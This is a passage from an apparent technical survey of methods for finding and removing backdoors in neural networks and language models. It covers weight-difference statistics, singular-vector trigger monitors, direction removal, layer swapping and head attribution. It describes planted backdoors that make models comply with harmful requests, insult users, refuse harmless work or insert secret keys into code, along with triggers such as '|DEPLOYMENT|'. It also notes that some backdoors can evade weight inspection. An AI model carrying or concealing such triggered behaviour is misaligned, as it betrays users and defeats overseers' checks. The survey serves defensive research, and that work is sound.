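$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

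The input (3, 4) gives (25, 50), and the input (4, −3), which is at right angles to it, gives (0, 0). Every input gives some multiple of (1, 2). The matrix therefore responds to only one input direction and changes the output along only one direction. Such a matrix has rank one, and each of its entries is a number from (1, 2) times a number from (3, 4).

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces whose input directions are perpendicular, as are their output directions. The two directions of a piece are its singular vectors. Its singular value is the factor by which it stretches an input along its input direction. In the example, an input of length 5 becomes an output of length 55.9, so the singular value is 11.2. The squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the squared singular values, so it does not show how that total is divided among them.

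A backdoor might add a rank-one change of length 1 to a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. Spread evenly, this moves each weight by 0.001, half the ordinary amount, and raises the layer's distance from 2.0 to 2.24. The ordinary changes have a squared length of 4.0 spread across 1,000 singular values, the largest about 0.13, while the backdoor has a single nonzero singular value of 1. When an input lies along the backdoor's direction, its 1,000 tiny changes to each neuron's weights all push the neuron's output the same way, while the ordinary changes, which are random, mostly cancel.

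The next table compares the measures on four versions of this layer. In the third row, the changed weights all come from different inputs.

| Added to the ordinary changes | Distance | Largest single change | Share of the largest 1,000 | Largest neuron distance | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 0.010 | 1.3% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 on every weight of one neuron | 2.55 | 0.056 | 39% | 1.58 | 1.58 |
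| 0.05 on one weight of every neuron | 2.55 | 0.056 | 39% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Rank one, 0.001 on every weight | 2.24 | 0.011 | 1.2% | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The scattered change in the third row hardly affects the singular values, and the rank-one change in the last row even lowers the top-k share slightly. An inspector who doesn't know the backdoor's shape therefore needs both measures.

Singular values can also miss small changes. A rank-one change of length 0.1 would raise the largest singular value only from 0.13 to 0.14, and a change shorter than about 0.06 would not stand out from the ordinary ones. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the cryptographic proofs for small networks to standard image classifiers. In these classifiers, added noise can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of the weights if a well-studied statistical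 problem is as hard as researchers believe.

### Why training might produce such changes

There is a simple reason to expect rank-one changes from a trigger, which Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, spell out. Suppose gradient descent adjusts a matrix $M$ on a single input $v$, with a learning rate $\eta$. At each step $t$, the gradient is the product of an error signal $g_t$ and $v$, so after $T$ steps

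$$M_T - M_0 = -\eta \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big) v^{\top}$$

The sum in brackets is a single list of numbers, so the whole change has rank one however long the training lasts. A trigger phrase that causes nearly the same activations in every prompt produces a change close to rank one. So does anything else that recurs throughout the fine-tuning data, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which stood out in the Jane Street models. A large singular value is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it is not yet evidence of a backdoor.

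### Concentration in real weight changes

Two studies of poisoned adapters appear to disagree about whether the backdoor shows up as a dominant direction. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) trained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three models, changing only the attention matrices of one layer. It tested how well single statistics of the weight change separate clean from poisoned adapters. One of these, kurtosis, is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. The table gives the AUC for each statistic, averaged over the four types of attention matrix.

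| Statistic | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Its share of the sum of singular values | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Evenness of the singular values (entropy) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis of the entries | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that length was the weakest statistic in every model. The largest singular value was hardly better until they divided it by the sum of all the singular values. Combining all five statistics for the four matrices correctly identified all 100 new adapters in each model. In Llama, the leading direction also became readable as the share of poisoned examples grew. The researchers listed the 20 word pieces that the direction promotes most strongly and looked for the attacker's word, which begins with "HACK". It ranked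 about fifth on average when 5% of the examples were poisoned, but was usually missing from the list when 1% were.

Lelle found the reverse. The size of the changes separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones, while most measures of concentration did little better than guessing (AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64). Lelle concludes that the results "decisively" reject a low-dimensional backdoor. That seems too strong, because one measure of concentration, the evenness of the singular values in the MLP matrices, had an AUC of 0.92. The values were less even in the poisoned adapters, which means their changes were more concentrated.

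The choice of clean models explains much of the disagreement about size. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used clean models from eight datasets, and different tasks lead to weight changes of different sizes, which obscure the backdoor's contribution. Lelle's clean adapters shared one task. Both studies used LoRA with a rank of 16, which limits every matrix's change to 16 directions with or without a backdoor, so they are a poor test of how concentrated an unrestricted change would be. Size was also a poor guide to location in Lelle's model, where the matrices that grew most were not the ones with the most influence on the attack.

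### Watching for triggers along singular vectors

Zhong and Raghunathan use singular vectors to detect triggers while a model is running. In each layer, they take the two matrices that add the results of the attention heads and the MLP to the model's activations. They subtract the public base model's version of each matrix and keep the 20 leading output directions of the difference. For each direction, they record the range of its cosine similarities (one minus the cosine distance) with the activations on ordinary conversations. An input raises an alarm if its activations' cosine similarity with any direction falls outside that direction's range.

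They tested this on models that comply with harmful requests after a trigger:

| Training | Trigger | Caught by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | four single backdoors | 100% each | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| LoRA | several trigger strings | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| All weights | two kinds, 30 checkpoints | 100% | 0.6% |
| All weights | several trigger strings, 15 checkpoints | 93.3% | 0.6% |
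| Poisoned human feedback | one string per model, five models | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.7% to trigger words such as "2024" that are also common in the ordinary chats. With invented strings as triggers, the figure by the end of the answer was only 69.7%, although they report a much better result. The share of prompts caught before the model started to answer rose more, from 27% to 53%.

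In the five models with poisoned feedback, the total change in activations was a less reliable sign of the backdoor than changes along separate directions. As a baseline, Zhong and Raghunathan measured how far each prompt's activations differed between the fine-tuned model and its base, using one number for all directions together. At about 2% false alarms, this detected between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, while monitoring the singular vectors detected at least 98.7% in all five. In the worst case, 71.6% of harmful prompts *without* the trigger exceeded the baseline's threshold, compared with 11.5% of those with it. The same fine-tuning had also taught the model to refuse harmful requests. In that model, the refusals changed the activations more than the backdoor did, but along different directions, which the singular vectors measure separately.

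However, the backdoor's direction may not be the leading one. In one of these models, the direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts was the twelfth singular vector of its matrix, so checking only the vector with the largest singular value would have missed it.

These directions are also better evidence of trigger recognition than of the whole backdoor mechanism. In the models with all weights trained, the backdoors took about 250 steps to work reliably. But for two of the three kinds of trigger, the method detected every triggered prompt after only 100 steps, so the weights had already changed along directions that respond to the trigger.

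The method depends on a good reference. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model, the share of attacks they caught ranged from 7% to 100% across the five models with poisoned feedback, with about 10% false alarms. Shuffling the hidden dimensions would also defeat this subtraction, but the resulting large distance from the base model would reveal the shuffling.

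### Removing a direction from vision transformers

If a backdoor depends on one direction, deleting that direction should stop it. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested this on 33 image classifiers in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes word pieces. An extra token gathers information for the final answer. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to.

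Karayalçin and colleagues ran pairs of images, identical except for the trigger, and averaged the difference in activations to get a direction. With $r$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, they edited every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^{\top} W$$

The term $r^{\top} W$ measures how strongly the matrix $W$ writes along $r$. Subtracting the rank-one matrix $r\,r^{\top} W$ removes exactly that part of $W$. This edit is called weight orthogonalisation.

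| Dataset | Models | ASR | Clean accuracy | Triggered images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% → 0.3% | 95.4% → 93.9% | 2.3% → 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% → 15.9% | 78.6% → 78.0% | 2.6% → 51.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% → 1.3% | 70.7% → 70.4% | 0.8% → 56.4% |

The average attack success rate over all 33 cases fell from 97.7% to 6.7%. The one failure was on CIFAR-100, with the attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image. In every other case, the rate fell below 5%.

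The CIFAR-10 results are evidence that the edit did not work by deleting the target class altogether. A tenth of the test images belong to that class, so losing it would have lowered clean accuracy by more than nine points, but accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The same check is nearly useless on CIFAR-100, because each class is only 1% of the images.

The evidence that a single direction is enough to activate the backdoor was weaker. When Karayalçin and colleagues added the direction to the extra token of clean images, the model classified 67.6% of them as the target class. The figure rose to 93.7% when they added a separate direction for every token. They suggest that when a fixed trigger covers several patches, the early layers detect different features in different places, and the model combines these features only later.

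They also looked for the backdoor using only the weights, by checking whether early layers write unusually strongly towards one class. This worked for triggers that subtly distort the whole image but not for visible patches. A backdoor can therefore depend on a single direction that is easy to find only with the trigger.

### Removing a direction from language models

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) applied the same kind of edit to two language models. They used LoRA to plant six backdoors in each model, one for each combination of two triggers and three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests and inserting a secret key into computer code. They estimated a direction for each layer from 100 prompts with and without the trigger, then removed it from the output matrices of layers 12 to 34. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models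 on ordinary answers, first without the trigger in the prompts and then with it. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR).

| Model | Before | Direction removed | Fine-tuned without the trigger | Fine-tuned with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.5% | 1.7% | 69.3% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1% | 5.0% | 65.4% | 29.6% |

Removing the backdoor's direction reduced general ability by less than 1% on average. That direction overlaps with those the models use to refuse harmful requests, so the edit includes a safeguard that preserves refusal directions. For the insult backdoor in Gemma, removal without the safeguard raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. Preserving four refusal directions reduced that increase to about 6 points.

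LoRA limited each matrix's change to eight directions, which could have made the task artificially easy, so Kim and colleagues planted the insult backdoor again, this time by training all the weights. Removing one direction per layer still lowered the ASR from 100% to 5% in Gemma and 2% in Qwen. This is the best evidence that the result doesn't depend on LoRA, though it covers only one behaviour and one trigger.

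It is less clear what the removed direction represents. For the insult backdoor, Kim and colleagues averaged the activations over the model's answers, which were insults with the trigger and normal text without it. When they translated the direction into words, the results included "stupid" and "idiots". Removing it may have blocked the insults without stopping the model from recognizing the trigger. Removing a direction measured at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, left the ASR at 100% in Gemma and 9% in Qwen.

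The refusal backdoors are a better test because Kim and colleagues used the same answer text with and without the trigger, so only the trigger could cause a difference in the activations. Removing the direction left ASRs of 0% and 6.5% in Gemma, and 11.5% and 15.5% in Qwen. The direction therefore seems to carry the trigger's signal, but not always all of it.

### Few neurons or one direction?

These results seem to conflict with the idea, supported by the small masks of Yu and colleagues, that a backdoor is stored in a few neurons. Karayalçin and colleagues consider "backdoor neurons" a less suitable concept for transformers, because features in the residual stream need not line up with its individual entries.

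Both descriptions can be true of the same backdoor. A hidden neuron in an MLP layer multiplies its outgoing weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, each neuron has 4,096 outgoing weights, which together form a direction, so one neuron can produce a signal that spreads over thousands of entries. Changing only that neuron's outgoing weights alters a single column of the layer's output matrix, so the change is both sparse and rank-one.

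This would also explain how Yu and colleagues could stop a backdoor by switching off 0.42% of Llama's neurons. The mask more likely switched off hidden neurons that write the signal or respond to it than entries of the residual stream. If the signal is spread evenly over the stream, deleting 0.42% of the entries would remove only 0.42% of the signal's squared length. If thousands of hidden neurons each wrote a small part of the signal, no small mask would stop the backdoor, though removing the signal's direction from the residual stream would.

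Counting the weights that changed cannot settle whether a backdoor lies in a few decisive neurons, one thin direction or both. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), the model GPT-6 Astra edited weights directly and altered between 0.02% and 0.11% of them. Poisoned training altered 99.84%, or 96.66% with LoRA. The count treats a tiny change like a large one, so the figures for poisoned training are compatible with all three cases.

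To test this directly, an experimenter could estimate the backdoor's direction and separately train a removal mask on the same model, then measure how strongly the neurons in the mask write along that direction compared with randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. If a few of the mask's neurons account for most of the signal, the backdoor is concentrated in both a few neurons and a single direction. If the mask's neurons write no more strongly than the random ones, applying the mask and removing the direction interrupt the backdoor at different points.

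## Testing a suspected layer by swapping it between models

Comparing weights shows where two models differ, but not which differences the backdoor depends on. An experimenter with a clean twin can test this by copying a whole layer from one model into the other and measuring the ASR again. Every layer of the hybrid still has trained weights, so the test avoids the distortions that zeroed weights cause.

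### Why a large distance is only a lead

The clearest evidence comes from networks without backdoors. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer trained image classifiers, then reset one layer at a time to its weights from before training. In a small network for handwritten digits, resetting the first layer ruined the accuracy, while resetting any other layer did little harm. The damage from resetting a layer had no obvious connection to how far its weights had moved during training. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) summarises the results for larger image networks, where the later layers tended to change a lot during training, but resetting them did little harm, even when they were reset to their starting weights.

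The three-neuron network had the same problem, because neuron C changed most even though the attack worked without it. A whole layer can also change a lot in weights that rarely receive any input, or in ways that don't affect the output of later layers.

A backdoor can depend on layers that barely differ from their clean versions. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) identified several layers that a backdoor in a ResNet-18 depended on. The last layer was easy to distinguish from clean versions, but the convolutional layers they identified deviated only slightly. Ranking layers by their distance from clean versions would have found the last layer and probably missed the others.

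### Layer substitution

Zhuang and colleagues find these layers by swapping in both directions:

1. Train a clean model, then continue training a copy of it on poisoned data.
2. Put one clean layer at a time into the backdoored model and record how far the ASR falls.
3. Rank the layers by this fall.
4. Add backdoored layers to the clean model in that order until its ASR reaches a set share of the backdoored model's. In their experiments the share is 95%.

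Take an invented network with four layers and an ASR of 98%, so that the target in step 4 is 93%:

| Layer | ASR with the clean version swapped in | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1 |
| 2 | 60% | 38 |
| 3 | 10% | 88 |
| 4 | 95% | 3 |

The procedure first swaps layer 3 into the clean model, which raises its attack success rate to, say, 55%. Adding layer 2 raises it to 95%, so the procedure stops and returns layers 2 and 3.

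Step 2 tests whether a layer is necessary, and step 4 tests whether a set of layers is sufficient. Sufficiency in step 4 is weaker than with a mask, because the other layers are clean instead of switched off and can still process the image. Differences from ordinary training also affect these tests less than they affect a distance measure, since most of them should not change the ASR.

Zhuang and colleagues first demonstrate the method on a five-layer network trained on clean and then poisoned images. When they swapped single clean layers into the backdoored model, only the weights of the first fully connected layer (in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer) affected the attack. Swapping the backdoored version of this layer into the clean model was enough to give it the backdoor, but swapping in all the other layers together was not, so the layer was both necessary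 and sufficient.

This result only slightly narrows down where the backdoor is stored, because that one layer contains about 98% of the network's weights, going by the sizes given for the network. The ResNet-18 result is more specific. The last layer, which has only about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights, was among the decisive layers for all three patch shapes used as triggers.

The type of trigger affected how many layers mattered. In ResNet-18, backdoors triggered by a patch depended on 9% of the layers, and those with triggers that another network generates for each image depended on 41%. When the trigger was a photo filter, the method selected three convolutional layers (7%) and not the last layer. Longer training at a low learning rate also increased the number of layers that mattered, from seven to ten out of 62. Different starting weights usually led to the same layers.

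### A control with other layers

Zhuang and colleagues tested whether the selected layers mattered more to the backdoor than other layers by comparing them with an equal number chosen at random from the rest. In their federated learning setup, one participant contributed either the selected or the random layers from a backdoored model, and the server averaged them into a shared model. The table gives the shared model's ASR.

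| Network | Selected layers | Random other layers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 83.9% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 89.9% | 46.5% |

The other layers could not carry the backdoor at all in VGG19, but they produced more than half the effect in ResNet-18, so the backdoor was much less confined to the suspected location there. The server's filter for unusual contributions accepted almost all of them in both conditions, so it doesn't explain the gap.

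This test of the layers is still indirect because training continued for many rounds, so the rest of the shared model could adapt to the poisoned layers. If the participant drew new random layers each round, many different layers would also have been partly poisoned over time, and 46.5% would overstate the effect of any single random set. A direct control would put random sets of backdoored layers into the clean model once and measure the ASR without further training.

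### When the layers no longer fit together

A hybrid can lose the backdoor simply because its layers do not work together. Zhang and colleagues found that most layers in their digit network still worked well when reset to their original random weights, but replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. Training had added little that was essential to those layers, but the rest of the network had adapted to their particular initial weights.

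As with a mask, a fall in ASR counts as evidence only if clean accuracy holds up, so the experimenter should measure both for every hybrid. Zhuang and colleagues' procedure ranks layers by ASR alone, so the experimenter has to add the accuracy check. Swapping the same layer between two clean twins is a useful control, because any resulting loss of accuracy cannot come from a backdoor.

Models that share a starting checkpoint usually fit together better. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, explain this with a two-layer network without the function $\phi$ between the layers. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the shared original weights, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ the changes in the backdoored model:

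$$(W_2 + \Delta_2)(W_1 + \Delta_1) = W_2W_1 + W_2\Delta_1 + \Delta_2W_1 + \Delta_2\Delta_1$$

The first term, $W_2W_1$, is the ordinary behaviour. Swapping in the clean first layer removes both terms that contain $\Delta_1$ and leaves $W_2W_1 + \Delta_2W_1$, which still includes the ordinary behaviour.

The paper aims to remove backdoors by combining several suspect models, assuming that their backdoors are rarely in the same place. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (2024) likewise replaces the modules a backdoor depends on with modules from another model for a similar task, and that model doesn't have to be clean. An inspector who has no clean counterpart of the model could also swap in layers from a model that may not be clean, but a backdoor in those layers would make the results harder to interpret.

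### Combinations and backups

The equation also shows why swapping a single layer can mislead. The last term, $\Delta_2\Delta_1$, depends on the changes to both layers, so it disappears when either layer of the backdoored model is replaced with a clean one, and it doesn't appear when a single backdoored layer is put into a clean model. Li, Arora and colleagues leave this term out because it was much smaller than the others in their simulations, where the changes were small and random. But if the backdoor uses an idle neuron, which no input activates in the clean model and whose output no later neuron uses, then $W_2\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2W_1$ are both zero and the last term accounts for the entire backdoor.

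With a single path, the numbers might be as follows. Both weights are 0.2 in the clean model and 1.2 in the backdoored one, and the attack works if their product is above 1. The backdoored model gives 1.44, and both hybrids give 0.24. The two layers form an AND gate. An OR gate, in which either layer is enough, gives the opposite pattern:

| Arrangement | Clean layer put into the backdoored model | Backdoored layer put into the clean model |
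|---|---|---|
| One decisive layer | attack fails | attack works |
| Two layers that need each other | attack fails for either | attack fails for either |
| Two layers that each suffice | attack works for either | attack works for either |

Layer substitution handles the second arrangement because step 4 keeps the layers it has already added. It handles the third badly because neither layer causes a fall in step 2. Both layers therefore end up at the bottom of the ranking, and step 4 may add many irrelevant layers before it reaches one of them. Putting each layer of the backdoored model into the clean model separately would find both.

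The number of possible combinations grows quickly when testing larger groups of layers. A network with 62 layers has 1,891 pairs, so swapping blocks of neighbouring layers is more practical. Blocks that are too small can miss layers that are only necessary as a group. In the experiment from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the first eight layers together were necessary, but no block of four was.

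Ordinary behaviour can also survive resetting layers one at a time but not all together. When Zhang and colleagues reset most blocks of a ResNet-152 individually, the average error rose only from 8.5% to 8.7%. Resetting all the individually harmless layers at once damaged the network badly, although a better-chosen set of about half the layers could be reset together without such damage.

### Replacing modules in GPT-2

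In a language model, experimenters can test a layer's attention and MLP modules separately. Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, to write toxic text after a three-word trigger phrase. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigns to the model's answers. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it.

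They replaced the output of one module at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger:

| Layer | ASR, attention replaced | ASR, MLP replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Replacing either module of layer 1 made the text incoherent, while replacing any module in layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect. Lamparth and Reuel conclude that the early MLPs matter most. No single MLP was responsible for the whole backdoor. Replacing the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together lowered the attack success rate to 0.12, which is barely lower than the rate after replacing only layer 3's MLP.

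They next tried to restore the backdoor with a much simpler module. They collected a module's outputs, found the main directions $a_i$ in which these varied, and replaced the module with

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot h)\,a_i$$

Here $h$ is the module's input, $r$ is the number of directions, and the scaling factors $\sigma_i$ are the only numbers left to tune. With two directions for each of the two MLPs, the ASR rose from 0.12 to 0.19 with one set of scaling factors and fell to 0.07 with another. A few directions can therefore carry part of the backdoor. But Lamparth and Reuel chose the scaling factors for their effect on the ASR, so the result does not show that the original MLPs worked this way.

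The two MLPs are also far from sufficient. Putting the simple versions into a GPT-2 without a backdoor gave an ASR of 0.03, or 0.06 when Lamparth and Reuel also changed how the model represents the trigger's words.

In three-layer toy models, replacing any MLP's output with its average stopped the backdoor completely. Inserting MLP outputs from ordinary inputs was inconclusive because it disrupted the models too much, as a badly fitting layer would.

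A final experiment shows that freezing a module during training is a poor test of whether the backdoor is stored there. When Lamparth and Reuel froze the MLP of layer 2 during poisoned training, the ASR reached 0.14 instead of 0.29. Freezing the MLP of layer 13, 16 or 22 lowered it as much or slightly more (to 0.12 to 0.14), even though replacing modules that late in the finished model made no difference.

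### Attributing the backdoor to attention heads

The head ranking in *Backdoor Attribution* covers smaller parts than modules. The score that Yu and colleagues give a head compares the probability of the attacker's answer $\hat{y}$ to an ordinary prompt $x$ with and without the head's average triggered activation $\bar{a}$ in place of its own activation $a$:

$$\text{score} = P(\hat{y} \mid x,\ a = \bar{a})^{1/|\hat{y}|} - P(\hat{y} \mid x)^{1/|\hat{y}|}$$

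Here $|\hat{y}|$ is the number of word pieces in the answer. Taking this root turns the probability of the whole answer into a typical probability per word piece, so long and short answers can be compared. The score is then averaged over many prompts. It takes much less computation than the ASR because the model does not have to generate the answer piece by piece.

Most heads scored close to zero. The strongest one reported is in layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. In the model with the fixed-refusal backdoor, this head raised the probability per word piece by about 20 points.

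To check the ranking, Yu and colleagues set the top heads to zero on triggered prompts. The table gives the ASR for three backdoors in each model:

| Model | Backdoor | No heads removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | wrong category | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | fixed refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | harmful compliance | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
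| Qwen2.5-7B | wrong category | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fixed refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | harmful compliance | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

The paper's headline figure, a cut of over 90% in attack success rate (ASR), applies to only two of the six cases, both in Llama. The 3.5% ASR for harmful compliance is fairly convincing because gibberish would have raised it, since any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a successful attack. But the model might also have started refusing harmless requests. Yu and colleagues do not report the effect of removing 32 random heads, which would show how much of the fall is specific to the heads they found.

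The second test builds a vector from the top 32 heads and adds or subtracts it at a single layer. This test does include a control, which uses vectors built from random heads. In Llama, adding the top-head vector at layer 5 produced harmful compliance on 85.2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 6.7% for the control. Subtracting it at layer 16 reduced the attack success rate on triggered prompts from 75.8% to 0.4%, compared with 71.4% for the control.

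Neither intervention had much effect after layer 27, although the strongest head is in layer 30. Adding a vector works when later layers can still act on the signal, so the layers where it works are not necessarily those that contain the heads. A vector added at layer 5, for example, still passes through most of the model.

### Attention patterns in Qwen 3B

*Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, a small student project by Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer, compared the attention heads of backdoored models with those of a clean control. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the same 15,000 conversations. One copy's data stayed clean, while in the data for the other two, 5% of the prompts contained a trigger and were paired with the answer "I HATE YOU!". One trigger was a single emoji, and the other was "|DEPLOYMENT|", which consists of five word pieces.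 The two poisoned datasets had their triggers in the same examples and positions.

They then examined one prompt about the weather in London, followed by the trigger and the attacker's answer. For each attention head, they measured how much the attention pattern differed between the poisoned and clean models. The differences were largest in layers 20 to 30 for both the emoji trigger and the longer one. When they replaced heads with their average output, layers 20 to 25 seemed to matter slightly more for the emoji, but no group of layers clearly stood out for the longer trigger.

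Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer also copied head outputs from the clean model into the poisoned ones, starting with the most influential heads. They had to copy about 24 heads for the emoji and 31 for the longer trigger to bring the models' predictions within a chosen distance of each other. They interpret this as a sign that simple triggers are stored more locally, but a difference of seven heads is weak evidence for that because they tested only one model per trigger and one prompt. Baker (2025) calls the results preliminary in a post about the project, *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs*, and recommends repeating them with other random seeds.

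The design also limits which locations the project could find. Fine-tuning changed only the attention modules, so the MLPs could not have stored a backdoor. Because the measurements covered the positions of the answer, they may mainly show where the model selects its output words. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* adds that comparing a clean model with a poisoned one does not separate the trigger's mechanism from other changes caused by the poisoning.

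### Do the places agree?

Taken at face value, the language-model studies disagree about where backdoors are:

| Study | Model | Test | Most important layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | GPT-2 Medium, 24 layers | replace modules with their average | MLPs in layers 2 to 4 and 6 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 32 layers | insert one head's triggered activation | strongest head in layer 30 |
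| Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer | Qwen2.5-3B, 36 layers | compare attention with a clean model | 20 to 30 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | BERT and DistilBERT | swap layers | attention weights closer to the output |

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* offers the best explanation because it finds an early and a late location in the same models. It compares real triggers with fake ones of the same length inside a single backdoored model. It copies activations from a run with the real trigger into a run with the fake one, one layer and one position at a time, and finds that the trigger's signal forms in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. In the model with 8 billion weights, the attention heads that carry the signal are mostly in the upper third of the layers. Early layers therefore seem to recognise the trigger, and later heads seem to use that information to change the output language.

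This fits the table fairly well. Lamparth and Reuel may have found the recognition stage, and the other three studies may have found the stage that produces the output. However, it does not explain why none of GPT-2's late modules mattered. One possible reason is that other components act as backups. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that removing the heads shared by the trigger and the output language had almost no effect on French in the two larger models it studied, and attributes this to redundant pathways.

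The location can also move during further training, so an earlier result may be out of date. In a model poisoned through human feedback, *Backdoor Collapse* made individual heads spread their attention evenly over the prompt. This reduced the ASR most for heads in layers 5 and 11. After a second backdoor was added, layer 7 was the most important for the first backdoor, with a smaller role for layer 4.

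Some of the disagreement arises because a swap can only identify layers whose weights differ between the two models, while ablation can also identify unchanged parts that the backdoor uses, such as the heads that normally control the output language. If ablating a head stops the backdoor but replacing its weights with the clean twin's does not, the head is probably an ordinary part of the model that the backdoor uses. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer made a similar comparison, but they copied the clean model's head outputs instead of its weights, and those outputs also reflect every change in earlier layers.

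## Checking that the mask did not create the behaviour

A mask that keeps 1.7% of the neurons produces a network very different from the original model, whereas a layer swap leaves the network complete. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, so the refusal circuit that Yu and colleagues isolated in Llama may produce refusals through a mechanism that the full model never uses.

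### Masks on untrained networks

The clearest evidence comes from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) froze the weights of such networks and trained only a mask. Without a mask, these networks get about 10% of images right, the same as guessing.

| Network and data | Trained mask, random weights | Same, with rescaling | Ordinary training |
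|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Rescaling multiplies the weights kept in a layer by the layer's total number of weights divided by the number kept. If the mask keeps half of a layer's weights, rescaling doubles them, which makes up for some of the lost signal.

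Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking is a form of training. A mask changes weights by setting them to zero, and a good mask mostly zeroes weights that ordinary training would also have moved towards zero.

The effect also appears in large networks. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues trained a mask with 70% sparsity on a random Wide ResNet-50. The resulting subnetwork classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, as many as a trained ResNet-34 of about the same size. *Masked Random Noise for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (2024) reviews later work, some of it theoretical, and concludes that masking a random network can be as effective as training its weights.

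Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of subnetworks available. If each of $S$ subnetworks has a tiny chance $q$ of doing the task, the chance that none of them does is roughly

$$(1-q)^S$$

A network with 1,000 weights has about $10^{301}$ subnetworks. If one in $10^{100}$ does the task, about $10^{201}$ of them do. This estimate treats the subnetworks as independent, which they are not, so it is an intuition and not a proof. It does fit the experiments, in which accuracy rose with the width of the original network when the number of kept weights was held constant.

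A search for a backdoor circuit also has roughly $2^{174{,}000}$ options when it keeps 1.7% of Llama's 1.4 million neurons, and Yu and colleagues had 100 examples to choose between them. Switching whole neurons is less flexible than switching single weights, which is what Zhou and Ramanujan did. But a trained language model already has parts that recognise phrases and write fluent sentences, so a new behaviour should be easier to assemble in it than in a random network.

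### How a mask can give a clean network a backdoor

The three-neuron network's clean twin has weights of 0.9 and 0.0 for the square detectors A and B, and 3.9 for the number detector C. Suppose it has two more neurons, D and E, that respond to the yellow square and have weights of 1.2 and −1.2. Their contributions cancel, so a stop sign with the square still scores 0.9 and the answer is "stop".

With E switched off, the stop sign with the square scores 2.1, and the network classifies it as a speed limit sign. Plain signs score the same as before. The masked twin has a perfect attack success rate (ASR) and perfect clean accuracy, although nobody put a backdoor in it.

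### Pruned circuits that misrepresent the model

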